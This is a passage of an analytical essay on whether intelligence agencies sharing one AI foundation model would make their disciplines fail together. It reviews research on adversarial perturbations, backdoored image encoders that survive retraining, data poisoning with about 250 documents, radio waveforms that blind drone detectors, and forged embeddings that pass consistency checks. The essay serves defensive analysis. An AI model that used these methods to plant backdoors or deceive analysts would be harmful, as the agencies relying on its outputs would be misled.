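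Some of these channels also belong to the same source. A resident's video could carry a false caption, a false voice-over and a false sign, which a model would process as separate modalities. But the video is one upload by one person, so an intelligence agency should count it as one open-source report. To corrupt several disciplines, the opponent would also have to put the message into the call and the satellite picture. Letters on a roof would have to be several metres high to show clearly in a satellite picture.

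People are likely to notice the most effective messages. In a study with 16 participants, everyone noticed the added voice at the volume that misled Qwen2.5-Omni 55% of the time. At a very low volume, participants missed the voice in 77% of their ratings, but the model gave the attacker's answer only 22% of the time, compared with 18% when the voice was muted. A linguist listening to the quarry call would find it strange if the man said the answer was "drilling rig".

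If the caller instead says in natural-sounding speech that he needs diesel for the drilling rigs, the opponent is using ordinary deception, which could fool a linguist as easily as a model. A shared model adds a new risk only where it accepts messages that a person would reject.

### One method, repeated for each stream

Zhang and colleagues came closest to showing that one method can attack very different inputs. Their technique worked on pictures, sounds and thermal images in ImageBind. In form B, the opponent can also use the same target for different inputs. He can move both the photograph and the recording towards the single embedding of "drilling rig", but he has to search for a separate perturbation for each. The posts need a different approach, because a word can't be changed by adding a small number to it. An opponent who writes the posts himself can choose other words.

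Zhang and colleagues chose their targets at random, so they did not test whether an attack could give a picture and a recording of one event the same false label. Nothing in their results suggests that this would be harder.

In form A, the opponent attacks one model and can aim directly at the answer he wants. Form C is less convenient because he needs each office's retrained copy or a good substitute. Liu and colleagues' detector resisted most of an attack built on the model it was derived from, which suggests that a common origin alone would not be enough for an attack to carry over.

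The same method can work even if the agency's models have nothing in common, but the opponent would then need access to three models, or convincing imitations of them, and would have to find a separate target in each. A shared model mainly makes a coordinated attack easier. This doesn't mean that one attack defeats everything, but the reduced effort may matter nearly as much in practice.

The quarry figures show how much, assuming as before that the opponent uses his attack at one hidden battery in four, that each alteration works 70% of the time, and that each stream otherwise misses a battery 10% of the time. The 70% is generous for the call and the posts, because no one has measured a comparable rate for either.

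| Streams the opponent attacks | Chance that all three streams miss a hidden battery |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Photograph | 0.26% |
| Photograph and posts | 1.4% |
| All three, with attacks that succeed or fail separately | 9.8% |
| All three, with attacks that succeed or fail together | 17.6% |

Three separate attacks give the opponent more than half of what he would get from a single perfect one. Most of the gain comes from reaching the last stream, because a single stream that he cannot attack still detects 90% of batteries. The defender could also add a fourth stream. If it detects 90% of batteries and the opponent cannot attack it, the 9.8% falls to about 1%. In the quarry, the radar's own transmissions are the obvious candidate.

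### Radio signals

An agency can learn about a radar from the pattern of its pulses, without words or pictures. Whether this stream is separate from the others depends on how the agency's software processes it, and researchers have taken two approaches.

One option is to build models only for radio. In *Radio-FM*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a family of foundation models on raw I/Q samples from 15 collections of radar and communications signals. *SpectrumFM* (2025) is another radio foundation model, intended for managing the use of radio frequencies. An agency that chose such a model would process its radio signals and imagery with separate encoders. An attack on the image encoder would have no route into the radio model, though several radio tasks could still fail together because they would share that model.

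The other route converts radio signals into spectrograms, which are images with time along one axis, frequency along the other, and colour or brightness showing signal strength. In *RF-GPT*, Zou, Tian and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, on spectrograms of about 120,000 simulated radio scenes. The larger version then identified the wireless technology in a spectrogram, such as 5G or Bluetooth, and the direction of the link where that applied, in 99.6% of tests, compared with 5% for the original model.

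By default, *RF-GPT* retrains only the language model and leaves the image encoder unchanged to preserve its general understanding of images. The same encoder can therefore process both photographs and radio signals, so *RF-GPT* is a public example of a backbone that imagery and signals could share. Fu and colleagues had already deceived Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base model for the larger version of *RF-GPT*, on about 80% of their overhead images.

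One limit on what an attacker could gain from this is that general models know very little about radio before they get special training. *Seeing Radio* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on identifying a radio signal's type from pictures of the signal, with ten options to choose from. They scored between 10% and 18%, where guessing would give 10%. Light further training raised two of them to between 77% and 91%. An error about launchers that a model learned from photographs and text is unlikely to affect how it reads a spectrogram, because it learned nearly all it knows about radio later. The error could still affect what the language model writes about a radar after identifying it.

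A signals office also has a reason to change the shared encoder. In *RF-GPT*, retraining the image encoder along with the language model raised the score for recognising signal types from 68% to 75% and the score for judging whether signals overlapped from 84% to 90%. Scores fell slightly on one of the five groups of tests. An office that cared only about radio would probably accept that loss, and its copy would diverge from the one the imagery agency uses.

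The opponent also has to get his alteration into the radio signal. An image attack may change the red, green and blue values of each pixel separately. In *RF-GPT*'s spectrograms, a fixed scale converts one number, the signal's strength, into all three values, so most such changes correspond to no radio signal. Brightening a spot in the spectrogram requires only extra energy at the right frequency and time, but a separate transmitter could darken one only by cancelling the original wave almost exactly.

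Attackers can avoid these problems by designing the radio wave itself instead of the picture. Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, did this to systems that find drones by running image detectors on spectrograms. They computed a short waveform to make the detectors miss one model of drone, then transmitted it in a loop while the drone was transmitting. In simulation, they limited the added signal to a tenth of the power of the drone's, and they matched that level in live tests.

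Five detectors normally missed 0.2% to 9.6% of the target drone's signals. With the added waveform, they missed 71.5% to 100% but still detected most signals from three other drones. In simulation, ordinary noise at the same power had almost no effect, so agencies that test their tools only with noise could miss this weakness. *RF-GPT* also performed fairly well despite common hardware faults, which lowered its score on one set of tests from 76% to 70% at worst, but that is weak evidence of how it would respond to a waveform designed to fool it.

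The drone tests took place in an office, with the drones three to seven metres from the antenna and not flying. An agency would normally listen to an air-defence radar from much farther away. But the opponent at the quarry owns the radar, so he could build the alteration into its pulses and would not need a second transmitter.

Gazit and colleagues tested whether their waveforms transferred between detectors. In simulation, a waveform they built without using a particular type of detector still cut that type's accuracy on the target drone from above 0.9 to between 0.33 and 0.64, where 1 is perfect. All the detectors read spectrograms. The team did not test whether an attack built on photographs would mislead a spectrogram detector, and neither *RF-GPT* nor *Seeing Radio* reports deliberate attacks.

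A brief literature search found no published test of that step from photographs to radio, though one may exist. This is the largest gap in the public evidence on whether one attack could cross disciplines. Researchers could start with an image encoder that processes both photographs and spectrograms. They could take a universal perturbation that causes errors on photographs, add it to spectrograms, and count the errors. If the perturbation had no effect, that would be a good reason to treat the radio stream as a separate check against such attacks, even with a shared encoder. If it did cause errors, researchers would still have to find a waveform that produced the same pattern at a distant receiver.

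The opponent can also defeat this stream in an older way, by leaving the radar switched off. He then loses the radar's warning of approaching aircraft, and the agency is left with the photograph, the call and the posts.

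## Do flaws in a pretrained model survive when each discipline retrains it?

In form C, each office retrains its own copy of one public encoder. Retraining can make a copy resist attacks built on the original, as it did for the detector Liu and colleagues tested. But every copy starts with the original's flaws, which may or may not survive retraining.

Flaws in a pretrained model can be deliberate or accidental. One deliberate flaw is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and later activates with a chosen trigger, such as a mark in a picture or a phrase in a text. The attacker can tamper with the model before releasing it, or can poison the data used to train someone else's model by adding harmful examples. Accidental flaws can arise because the developer had almost no pictures of a certain launcher, or because the encoder handles haze badly. An attacker can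 design a backdoor to survive retraining, whereas an accidental flaw survives only if the new training data happen not to correct it.

### One tampered encoder, three classifiers

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) introduced the first backdoor attack on image encoders trained on unlabelled pictures. The attack alters an encoder so that any picture with a small coloured square in it receives nearly the same embedding as a picture the attacker has chosen, such as one of a truck. Ordinary pictures keep roughly their old embeddings. A developer who trains a classifier on top of this encoder, using clean data, teaches it that embeddings in that region mean "truck". The classifier then interprets the embeddings it receives correctly, but labels every picture with the square as a truck.

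Jia and colleagues tampered with one encoder so that it carried backdoors for three tasks: reading traffic signs, reading house numbers and recognising everyday objects. The trigger succeeded on 93% of the traffic signs and on all of the house numbers and everyday objects. None of the three classifiers lost accuracy on ordinary pictures, so a routine acceptance test would have passed them all. The attack also worked on OpenAI's CLIP, with success rates above 99%, even when the classifier only compared the picture's embedding with those of a few written labels. Many form B systems assign labels this way, so tampering with the image encoder alone would be enough to corrupt their image stream.

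The attacker had to choose the tasks in advance and supply an example picture of each target, and the finished classifier had to recognise that example. The trigger worked 99.7% of the time with one truck picture, but only 12% and 0.2% with two others, because the classifier misread those trucks. Using all three pictures together solved the problem.

More importantly for form C, the developers of the three classifiers in these tests did not retrain the encoder. They trained only the part on top. An office that does the same, perhaps because it has few labelled pictures, should expect to inherit a backdoor of this kind intact.

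### Retraining the whole encoder

For several years, retraining every layer on clean data looked like a fairly good way to remove a backdoor. In one early test, a backdoor that worked 99% of the time stopped working altogether when the victim retrained all the layers instead of leaving some fixed. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina et al., 2026) cites that result and describes an attack designed to survive full retraining. Some of its tests used overhead images, which makes them the closest public evidence on the satellite stream.

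In the main overhead test, the victim took an encoder pretrained on everyday photographs and retrained all of it on clean pictures from RESISC, a public collection of overhead scenes in 45 categories. The attacker wanted the model to label pictures with the trigger "parking lot". Before retraining, the tampered encoder did this for 0.01% of those pictures, so an agency that inspected it on arrival would have seen nothing odd. After retraining, it did so for 87% and labelled 93% of ordinary pictures correctly. The best earlier attack that aimed for a particular label reached 22%.

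That test generously assumed that the attacker could prepare with other pictures from the same collection. Jin and colleagues therefore ran a harder test for the attacker, who prepared with RESISC while the victim retrained on UC Merced, a different collection of overhead pictures. The table counts only pictures of other scenes that the trigger caused the model to label "parking lot".

| Encoder | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Turned into "parking lot" | Best earlier targeted attack |
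|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89% | 87% | 18% |
| CLIP | 92% | 49% | 0.6% |
| DINOv2 | 91% | 40% | 5% |

The CLIP figure is uncertain by about 17 points either way because the five runs varied considerably. Even so, an imagery office that downloaded a tampered CLIP and retrained it would have kept a backdoor that worked roughly half the time.

The attack has limits that matter for corroboration. Both collections contain parking lots, and the attacker has to foresee the victim's task and the meaning of its labels. The attack sometimes fails even when the two tasks share a subject. When Jin and colleagues prepared a backdoor with photographs of house numbers and the victim retrained on handwritten digits, the success rate fell from 45% to 0.04%. They do not claim that the attack works on unrelated tasks.

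A backdoor designed for overhead photographs would therefore probably do nothing in a copy that the signals agency had retrained on spectrograms. To reach both disciplines, an opponent would need to plant a separate backdoor for each, guess both sets of labels, and get a trigger into both data streams. Jia and colleagues showed that one encoder can hold three backdoors, but they did not retrain it. Jin and colleagues showed that backdoors can survive retraining, but they tested only one task at a time. There appears to be no published test of whether multiple backdoors in one encoder survive retraining for different tasks. Such a test would show whether a planted flaw in form C could make several disciplines fail together.

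The trigger is also hard to deliver. Jin and colleagues added a pattern to the whole image file, and the opponent at the quarry cannot alter the satellite's files. In principle, an object in the scene can act as a trigger. The review *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes a test in which a sticker on a stop sign made a tampered model read it as a 100 km/h speed limit. It also covers the earliest backdoors in satellite image classifiers, which responded to a white patch on the picture. A painted roof might work too, if the model still responded to it under different lighting and from different angles, but neither *BadEncoder* nor *Poison-then-Hide* tested such a trigger from overhead.

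There is also no obvious equivalent for encoders pretrained on satellite imagery. Jin and colleagues started from encoders trained on general photographs. *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022) noted that researchers had rarely studied backdoor attacks in remote sensing, and four years later research had only partly filled that gap.

Results from other kinds of model suggest that survival varies widely. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) planted backdoors in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. After users retrained the models on clean data, the backdoors still worked 95% and 92% of the time in two simulators and 80% of the time on real robots. An earlier attack worked between 32% and 39% of the time. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a language model with a hidden behaviour was retrained on the unrelated task of sorting news articles.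 The hidden behaviour's success rate dropped to about 40%, while the model sorted news with 91.55% accuracy, almost identical to a clean model's 91.68%.

The language result applies to the quarry more directly than the picture result does, because the call's transcript and the posts may both go to retrained copies of one language model. An opponent could use one backdoor to affect both streams by having the caller say a trigger phrase and putting the same phrase in a post. If the backdoor worked 40% of the time in each stream, both reports would be wrong at once between 0% and 40% of the time, and 16% of the time if the two copies failed independently. The phrase would also have to sound natural and come through the transcription software unchanged.

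### Searching for a backdoor and removing it

Jin and colleagues tried seven defences against their own attack. Two of them search a model for signs of a trigger. These found nothing in the dormant encoders and flagged only one of five retrained models, for which the tool marked the wrong labels as suspicious.

Removing the backdoor blindly was not much easier. One method deletes the parts of a network that stay inactive on ordinary pictures. Applied before retraining, it cut the backdoor's success rate from 87% to 60%. Applied afterwards, it cut the rate to 20% but also reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures from 93% to 62%. More clean training restored the accuracy but raised the success rate to 48%. Another method trains the suspect encoder to imitate a clean one. It cut the success rate to below 4%, but further clean training raised it again, to as much as 47%.

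An office that cleans its model and then checks that it is harmless could therefore bring the backdoor back in its next routine update. It would need to repeat the check after each round of training, and none of the checks above was reliable.

A tool called CLIP-Inspector did much better. It flagged all five of the tampered CLIP models and reduced the attack's success rate to 2%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures was 95%. It works only on CLIP, but many public systems descend from CLIP, so it would cover a fair part of the problem. Jin and colleagues take this as a reason to build similar tools for other designs. The tool's success also suggests that backdoors of this sort can be detected.

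### A few hundred poisoned documents

An attacker who tampers with an encoder must get the victim to download the altered version. Poisoning the training data instead can let the developer build and distribute the flawed model, so agencies would get it from a source they trust.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether poisoning a large model takes a fixed share of its training data, as many researchers assumed until recently. They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They gave larger models proportionally more text, as is usual, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

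The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all. The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was supposed to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. They measured success by how much less predictable the text became after the trigger.

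The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. With 250, the rise in unpredictability was more than four times the level at which text visibly degrades. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. An attacker would therefore need to publish roughly the same number of web pages, a few hundred, whatever the model's size, provided that the developer collects them and does not filter them out.

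The finding covers only a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and an analyst would notice that something was wrong. A hidden rule that made a model describe launchers as mining equipment would be far more useful to an opponent, but Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. Leading commercial models are also probably much larger than 13 billion parameters.

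For form C, the most important gap is that the researchers did not test whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. They call earlier findings on this question inconclusive. In a related side experiment, they trained an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, but they had too few cases to explain the differences.

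Retraining can also introduce a backdoor. Souly and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available Meta model, on mixtures of clean and poisoned examples. The attack's success again depended mainly on the absolute number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They note that developers often gather such data through outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Two agencies that retrain their copies on material from the same contractor could end up with the same backdoor even if the original model was clean. Shared labelling programmes such as NGA's Sequoia carry the same risk.

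### Haze, noise and blur

Satellite images can be damaged without an adversary's involvement. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) measured how well pretrained models for overhead imagery cope with damaged images. It simulated twelve kinds of damage in high-resolution optical images, including cloud, haze, noise, blur, missing strips of data and changes of angle, each at five levels of severity. The six tasks ranged from labelling a whole scene to answering questions about it.

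The encoder's training method greatly affected how much accuracy it lost. Encoders trained to fill in hidden parts of a picture lost 12 to 29 percentage points of accuracy at labelling scenes, averaged over all kinds of damage. CLIP-type encoders, which learn to match pictures with text, lost 5 to 8 points, and models that combine an image encoder with a language model lost 4 to 5. Li and colleagues suggest that learning from text directs an encoder towards the meaning of a scene and away from fine detail, which damage destroys first.

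In form C, one encoder serves several tasks, so it is more useful to compare different tasks built on the same encoder. The table shows the share of its normal score that each task lost, calculated from Li and colleagues' results. SatMAE learned by filling in hidden parts of satellite images, and RemoteCLIP, here in its larger version, learned from overhead images and text.

| Encoder | Damage | Labelling the scene | Outlining land cover | Detecting objects |
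|---|---|---|---|---|
| SatMAE | Haze | 61% | 24% | 5% |
| SatMAE | Noise | 1% | 30% | 6% |
| RemoteCLIP | Haze | 2% | 11% | 5% |
| RemoteCLIP | Noise | 1% | 20% | 9% |

SatMAE's weaknesses varied by task. Haze ruined its scene labels but barely affected its object detection, while noise damaged its outlines and had almost no effect on the scene labels. If the imagery agency used SatMAE both to label scenes and to detect vehicles, a hazy morning at the quarry would probably spoil the labels but leave the vehicle detections usable. The comparison is rough because each task used a different set of images and a different scoring method. Li and colleagues also report average scores, which do not show whether two tools fail on the same images.

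Retraining made GeoChat, a model that describes overhead pictures, less sensitive to damaged pictures in some tasks but not in another. Li and colleagues compared the model before and after further training on pictures similar to the test pictures. Its scores on clean pictures rose sharply. When the pictures were damaged, the share of its score that it lost stayed at about 4% for writing captions, but fell from 2.8% to 1.5% for answering questions and from 11.8% to 5.7% for locating a described object. The losses shrank in those two tasks even though the training did not target damaged pictures.

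Weather and sensor faults are a common-mode problem mainly within imagery. For example, haze may mislead two offices that run copies of one encoder on the same photograph. *REOBench* did not include radar images.

A gap in the original model's knowledge, such as a failure to recognise a particular launcher, could still affect several disciplines. Each office can close such a gap if it has examples to retrain on. But an office collects examples of a launcher only after someone has recognised it, so a new type is likely to be missing from every office's retraining data at the same time.

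### Does sharing always make errors alike?

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed mathematically that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether offices should share it. Until now it has seemed natural that offices sharing a model will share its mistakes, and that they should accept this only if the model is accurate enough to compensate.

Their model has two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own fallible judgement or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and the second takes the best remaining candidate on its list. Under fairly mild conditions, there is always some algorithm, more accurate than either firm's own judgement, that both firms will prefer to use even though they would hire better people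 on average if neither used it. This happens without any attack or sudden change.

The reason is that when the firms share a ranking, the second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice. With its own ranking, it usually gets its own first choice, and the first choice from an independent ranking can be better than the second choice from a slightly more accurate one.

Something similar could happen in intelligence. Suppose two offices can each use one satellite pass to check a site from a long list of suspected missile sites. If they check a shared model's top two choices, which are right 70% and 45% of the time, they find 1.15 real sites on average. If each office instead checks its own first choice, which is right 65% of the time, they find nearly 1.3, provided the list is long enough that they rarely pick the same site. Each office would still find the shared model's first choice more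 accurate than its own, 70% to 65%.

If the shared algorithm is much better than the firms' own judgement, sharing it gives better results, since a nearly perfect ranking would send the two offices to two real sites. The firms in the theorem compete for candidates and never check each other's conclusions, so the theorem does not measure how much corroboration is lost when offices share a model. It also assumes that both firms receive an identical ranking, which describes form A much better than form C.

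*Picking on the Same Person* tested what happens when systems are similar but not identical. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues divided the rate at which all the models failed on the same person by the rate expected if they failed independently. A result of 1 means the failures are unrelated, and a higher result means the models tend to fail the same people. By this measure, the three quarry streams with *c* at 2% would score about 13 for missed batteries.

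The first experiments tested the effect of shared training data. In one arrangement, models for different tasks, such as predicting whether someone is employed and whether they have health insurance, learned from the same people's records. In the other, each model learned from different people drawn from the same source. Models that shared records generally made errors about the same people more often, although their error rates were almost identical to those of the other models. There were exceptions, partly because failures common to all the models are rare and their counts vary a lot.

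They then tested shared models on photographs of celebrities. The task was to tell whether a person was wearing earrings and, separately, a necklace. They built each pair of models in three ways: by adding a simple classifier to CLIP's unchanged embeddings, by retraining all of CLIP, and by training CLIP's architecture from random numbers on only the celebrity photographs. The pair trained from random numbers had the most errors in common, followed by the pair using unchanged embeddings and then the retrained pair. They had expected the unchanged embeddings to produce the most shared errors and training from random numbers the fewest.

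They conjecture that the models trained from scratch also had the celebrity photographs in common and picked up the quirks of that collection. CLIP had already learned from a far larger set of pictures, which may have protected the models retrained from it from those quirks. If this conjecture is right, an agency would not necessarily gain independence by refusing a common pretrained encoder. Two offices that each trained a model from scratch on the same archive and labels could end up with more errors in common than two offices that retrained copies of CLIP.

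With both CLIP and RoBERTa, a language model adapted to four text-classification tasks, leaving the original model unchanged and adding a classifier produced more similar failures than retraining everything. The backdoor experiments point the same way. Jia and colleagues' trigger worked almost perfectly on classifiers built on an unchanged encoder, while most of the older attacks in Jin and colleagues' tests failed after full retraining. If an office has enough labelled examples, full retraining would probably make its errors less like those of other offices, although a backdoor designed to survive retraining could remain.

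How much of the original model an office has kept is a less reliable guide to whether its model will fail in the same ways as others. For RoBERTa, Bommasani and colleagues tried a method that adjusts only a small set of parameters, so the adapted models still had 99.92% of their parameters in common. In that test, their failures were about as similar as those of fully retrained models, and less similar than those of models that kept the original unchanged. The four tasks had no documents in common, so the test compared failure rates for text about men and text about women, and could not show whether two models misread the same document.

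## Can one shared model notice that one of its streams is false?

A shared backbone would be easier to justify if it could also detect deception. One model that receives the photograph, the call and the posts can compare them, whereas separate pipelines each analyze their own source in isolation. Experiments on public models offer partial support. Models can learn to discount one false input when the others are genuine, but standard models do not do so by default, and a check that relies on the attacked encoder can wrongly count a forgery as corroboration.

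### The case for processing the streams together

Munsell argues in The Cipher Brief that camouflage would work less well against a fused model, and the arithmetic behind the argument is sound. Suppose netting over the quarry leaves each of three sensors with only a hint, enough to raise the chance of a battery from 10% to 40%. If each pipeline reports only what is more likely than not, none will report the battery. But a hint of that strength has a likelihood ratio of 6. Three independent hints multiply the odds by 216, from 1:9 to 24:1, or a probability of 96%. A system that combined the hints before applying any threshold would report the battery.

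Munsell expects a single number in the embedding to respond to missile sites whether or not they are camouflaged. An analyst could use that number to find a site, but it wouldn't show that the optical image disagreed with the other data, so the analyst would lose the evidence that someone was trying to hide the site.

*Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of combining sensors to detect camouflaged vehicles. The drone carried a thermal camera, a camera that records 25 narrow bands of red and near-infrared light, and a camera that records polarisation, a property of reflected light that varies with the surface material. It carried no radar. The dataset contains 3,726 sets of images covering five kinds of vehicle, including metal and plastic missile vehicles. The vehicles filled about 0.03% of the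 picture or less. The table reports mean average precision, a standard measure of how well software detects and locates objects, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Approach | Score | Share of vehicles found |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera alone | 73.1 | 52% |
| Multispectral camera alone | 75.7 | 59% |
| Polarisation camera alone | 77.2 | 62% |
| All images stacked into one network | 78.3 | 64% |
| Best-scoring network that merges the cameras' features | 77.1 | 65% |
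| Three separate detectors and a vote | 82.7 | 70% |

Comparing the sensors clearly helped, but the most successful system used a separate detector for each camera instead of a shared model, and compared only their finished detections. It accepted a vehicle when at least two detectors marked the same place, and accepted a lone detection only if its confidence was above 0.75. Wang and colleagues attribute the merging networks' weaker results mainly to inconsistent and redundant information from the different cameras. Images that did not line up pixel for pixel also hurt the results, especially for one of the networks, so better alignment might narrow the gap. Wang and colleagues also assume that the three detectors rarely make the same mistake, although all three use one design. An opponent who hides a launcher from two of the three cameras will usually defeat the vote.

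### How a forgery can pass a consistency check

In form B, the simplest check compares embeddings. If *x*₁ is the photograph, *x*₂ is the recording, and θ₁ and θ₂ are their encoders, the software raises an alarm whenever

cos(θ₁(*x*₁), θ₂(*x*₂)) < τ,

where τ is a threshold that the agency sets by looking at genuine pairs. Suppose an opponent has altered the photograph of a real battery so that its embedding sits beside "drilling rig", but the man on the telephone still asks for diesel for the launchers. The similarity falls, and the check works.

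The opponent can also alter a picture so that its embedding agrees with the other stream. To make the agency believe in a battery that doesn't exist, he stages the call, which is ordinary deception, and posts a picture of the empty quarry, altered so that its embedding sits beside "air-defence battery". To deceive a person, he would need a picture that showed launchers, but the check uses only the embeddings, and they agree. The forged pair may even score higher than an honest pair, because altered pictures can match a false label more closely than genuine pictures match a true one. Software that presents the score as support would count the forgery as corroboration.

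For some kinds of input, the threshold is also hard to set. In ImageBind, Zhang and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.076 between unaltered thermal images and their correct labels, against 0.053 for wrong labels. The standard deviations were 0.02 to 0.04, so a threshold high enough to reject most wrong labels would also reject many correct ones. Altered thermal images reached a similarity of 0.42 with their false labels.

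This objection applies when the check uses the attacked encoder, or another encoder to which the attack transfers. None of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues built on ImageBind worked against AudioCLIP, so a check using AudioCLIP would not have repeated the error. A second encoder gives less protection if it is related to a publicly available model, since attacks built on two CLIP models together worked against both ImageBind and AudioCLIP.

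The objection is weakest when the opponent can alter only one stream and the others describe the site truthfully. If he hides the launchers in the photograph, it will not agree with a genuine call about them. The check should therefore work better against hiding a real battery than against inventing a false one. When the battery is invented, a staged call can agree with the false photograph, and the absence of local posts does not contradict either of them.

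### One false input among three

*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tested whether two genuine inputs outweigh a false one, using three tasks with three inputs each. One system recognised actions in kitchen videos from pictures, motion and sound. Another located cars, pedestrians and cyclists from a camera, a laser scanner and depth estimates made with a stereo camera. The third used text, voice and video to judge whether a film review was positive. The researchers had full access to the models and attacked one input at a time, making small changes to pictures and sound or replacing one word per sentence.

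| Task | Attacked input | Standard system, no attack | Standard system, attacked | Specially trained system, attacked | Attacked input left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions | Picture | 30 | 0 | 17 | 22 |
| Kitchen actions | Sound | 30 | 0 | 22 | 26 |
| Finding cars | Camera | 94 | 14 | 85 | 90 |
| Finding cars | Laser scanner | 94 | 2 | 88 | 93 |
| Review positive or negative | Sound | 80 | 57 | 73 | 79 |
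| Review positive or negative | Text | 80 | 40 | 66 | 70 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for cars, which are scored by average precision. The last column gives the result when the researchers knew which input was false and built a system without it.

Two genuine inputs did little to protect the standard systems. Altering any one input reduced the kitchen system's performance to zero. The attacks worked even when the attacker did not know how the system combined its inputs.

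Training a separate model for each input did not help either when Yang and colleagues averaged the models' scores. Accuracy on kitchen actions still fell from 28% to 0%. In an average, one extreme score can outweigh two moderate ones. For example, if an altered photograph scores "drilling rig" at 12, the call and the posts each score "launcher" at 3, and all other scores are 0, the averages are 4 for the rig and 2 for the launcher. A majority vote would have chosen the launcher. *When One Modality Sabotages the Others* (2025) uses the term "modality sabotage" for this kind of failure, in which one confident error changes the combined decision.

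Yang and colleagues proposed a remedy called odd-one-out training. They added a small network that takes the features from the three encoders and estimates the probability that each input is false and the probability that all three are genuine. The system then computes four combined results, three that each leave out one input and one that uses them all, and weights them by those probabilities. The researchers trained these added parts on attacked inputs and left the encoders unchanged. They then attacked the finished system using full knowledge of the defence.

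The trained system came close to the best possible result on driving and fairly close on film reviews, but recovered only partially on kitchen actions. These results are good evidence against the strongest version of the objection, because the added network took its features from the encoder that the attack had fooled, and the other two inputs supplied the contradiction. However, each input had its own encoder, so the study does not show how one general model would behave in form A.

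The added network worked best when the inputs overlapped. In driving data, where camera and scanner record the same road, it identified the altered input 94% to 98% of the time. In kitchen videos, where sound and motion carry different information, the rate was 73% to 89%. Intelligence disciplines are probably more like the kitchen videos, since a photograph of vehicles and a call about diesel share little information. That lack of overlap helped keep the disciplines' errors independent, but it also gives an automatic check less to compare.

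False alarms would also be a practical problem. The network wrongly flagged about 4% of unaltered driving inputs and 33% of unaltered kitchen inputs. If an agency checked 1,000 sites and an opponent had tampered with one, there would be about 40 false alarms at the driving rate or 330 at the kitchen rate.

One result favours shared processing. Comparing the encoders' features worked better than comparing the outputs of separate models. On kitchen videos, comparing features caught an altered motion input 89% of the time, while comparing outputs caught it only 41% of the time. An all-source analyst who compares finished reports also works from outputs, so a joint model may have access to discrepancies that the reports leave out.

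All of this assumes that only one input is false. If the opponent forges both the photograph and the posts so that they agree, the genuine call is the one that doesn't match, and a system trained this way would tend to discard it. Analysts made a similar mistake when they explained away the satellite images that contradicted Curveball. Yang and colleagues left attacks on several inputs at once to future work.

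### Defences since then

*MMCert* (2024) describes its method as the first provable defence for models with several inputs. The method guarantees a minimum level of performance if the attacker changes no more than a fixed number of elements in each input. The guarantee covers simultaneous attacks on all the inputs, but a faint change to every pixel would exceed the limit.

Later studies also found that some inputs are much easier to attack than others. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) showed that attackers gain by concentrating on the weakest ones. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) tested three shared embedding spaces, including ImageBind. One of them, UniBind, labelled 83% of ordinary pictures correctly, but labelled none of the three-dimensional scans correctly after very small changes. Sharing a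 space did not protect all modalities equally. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes research in which training against attacks on one channel reduced resistance on others, so an agency that hardened only its imagery encoder would need to test the other streams again.

The effect of an ordinary fault depends on which input fails. *Efficient Multimodal Beam Prediction for Real-World 6G UAV Communications via Image-Position-Synthetic Fusion* (2026) combined camera images with a synthetic input to choose a radio beam for a drone. When the camera image went black, the combined model was right 45% of the time and the image-only model 23%. But even mild damage to the synthetic input left the combined model 1.3 points below the image-only one, because it could not shift its reliance to the healthier input. *MER-DG* (2026) reduced such losses on kitchen videos with training that keeps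 each encoder useful on its own.

Some newer defences do look for conflicts inside the model. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) presents FlowGuard, which compares the predictions a model makes from text alone, from the picture alone and from both together. Trained only on harmless inputs, FlowGuard cut the success rate of attacks it had not seen from over 90% to under 15% and reduced normal performance by less than 3%. This is the best counter-example to the objection, because a forger has to control how three predictions relate to one another and not just one similarity score. However, those attacks aimed to get harmful requests past safety rules by spreading them across text and pictures, not to hide a launcher. For forged embeddings, *Breaking the Illusion* (2025) proposes a defence that uses generative models and a consensus of their results. It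 substantially reduced the attack success rate on leading encoders without further training.

### Registering a conflict without reporting it

A model's internal numbers may reflect a conflict between its streams, but this helps the analyst only if the conflict appears in the answer. *Senses Wide Shut* (Nguyen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models point out false details in questions about 500 film clips. Each question contained one false detail, such as a blue shirt when the shirt was maroon, and the model could answer that the visual or audio detail was wrong. Seven of eight open models chose the correct rejection for at most 16% of the false visual details and 7% of the false audio ones.

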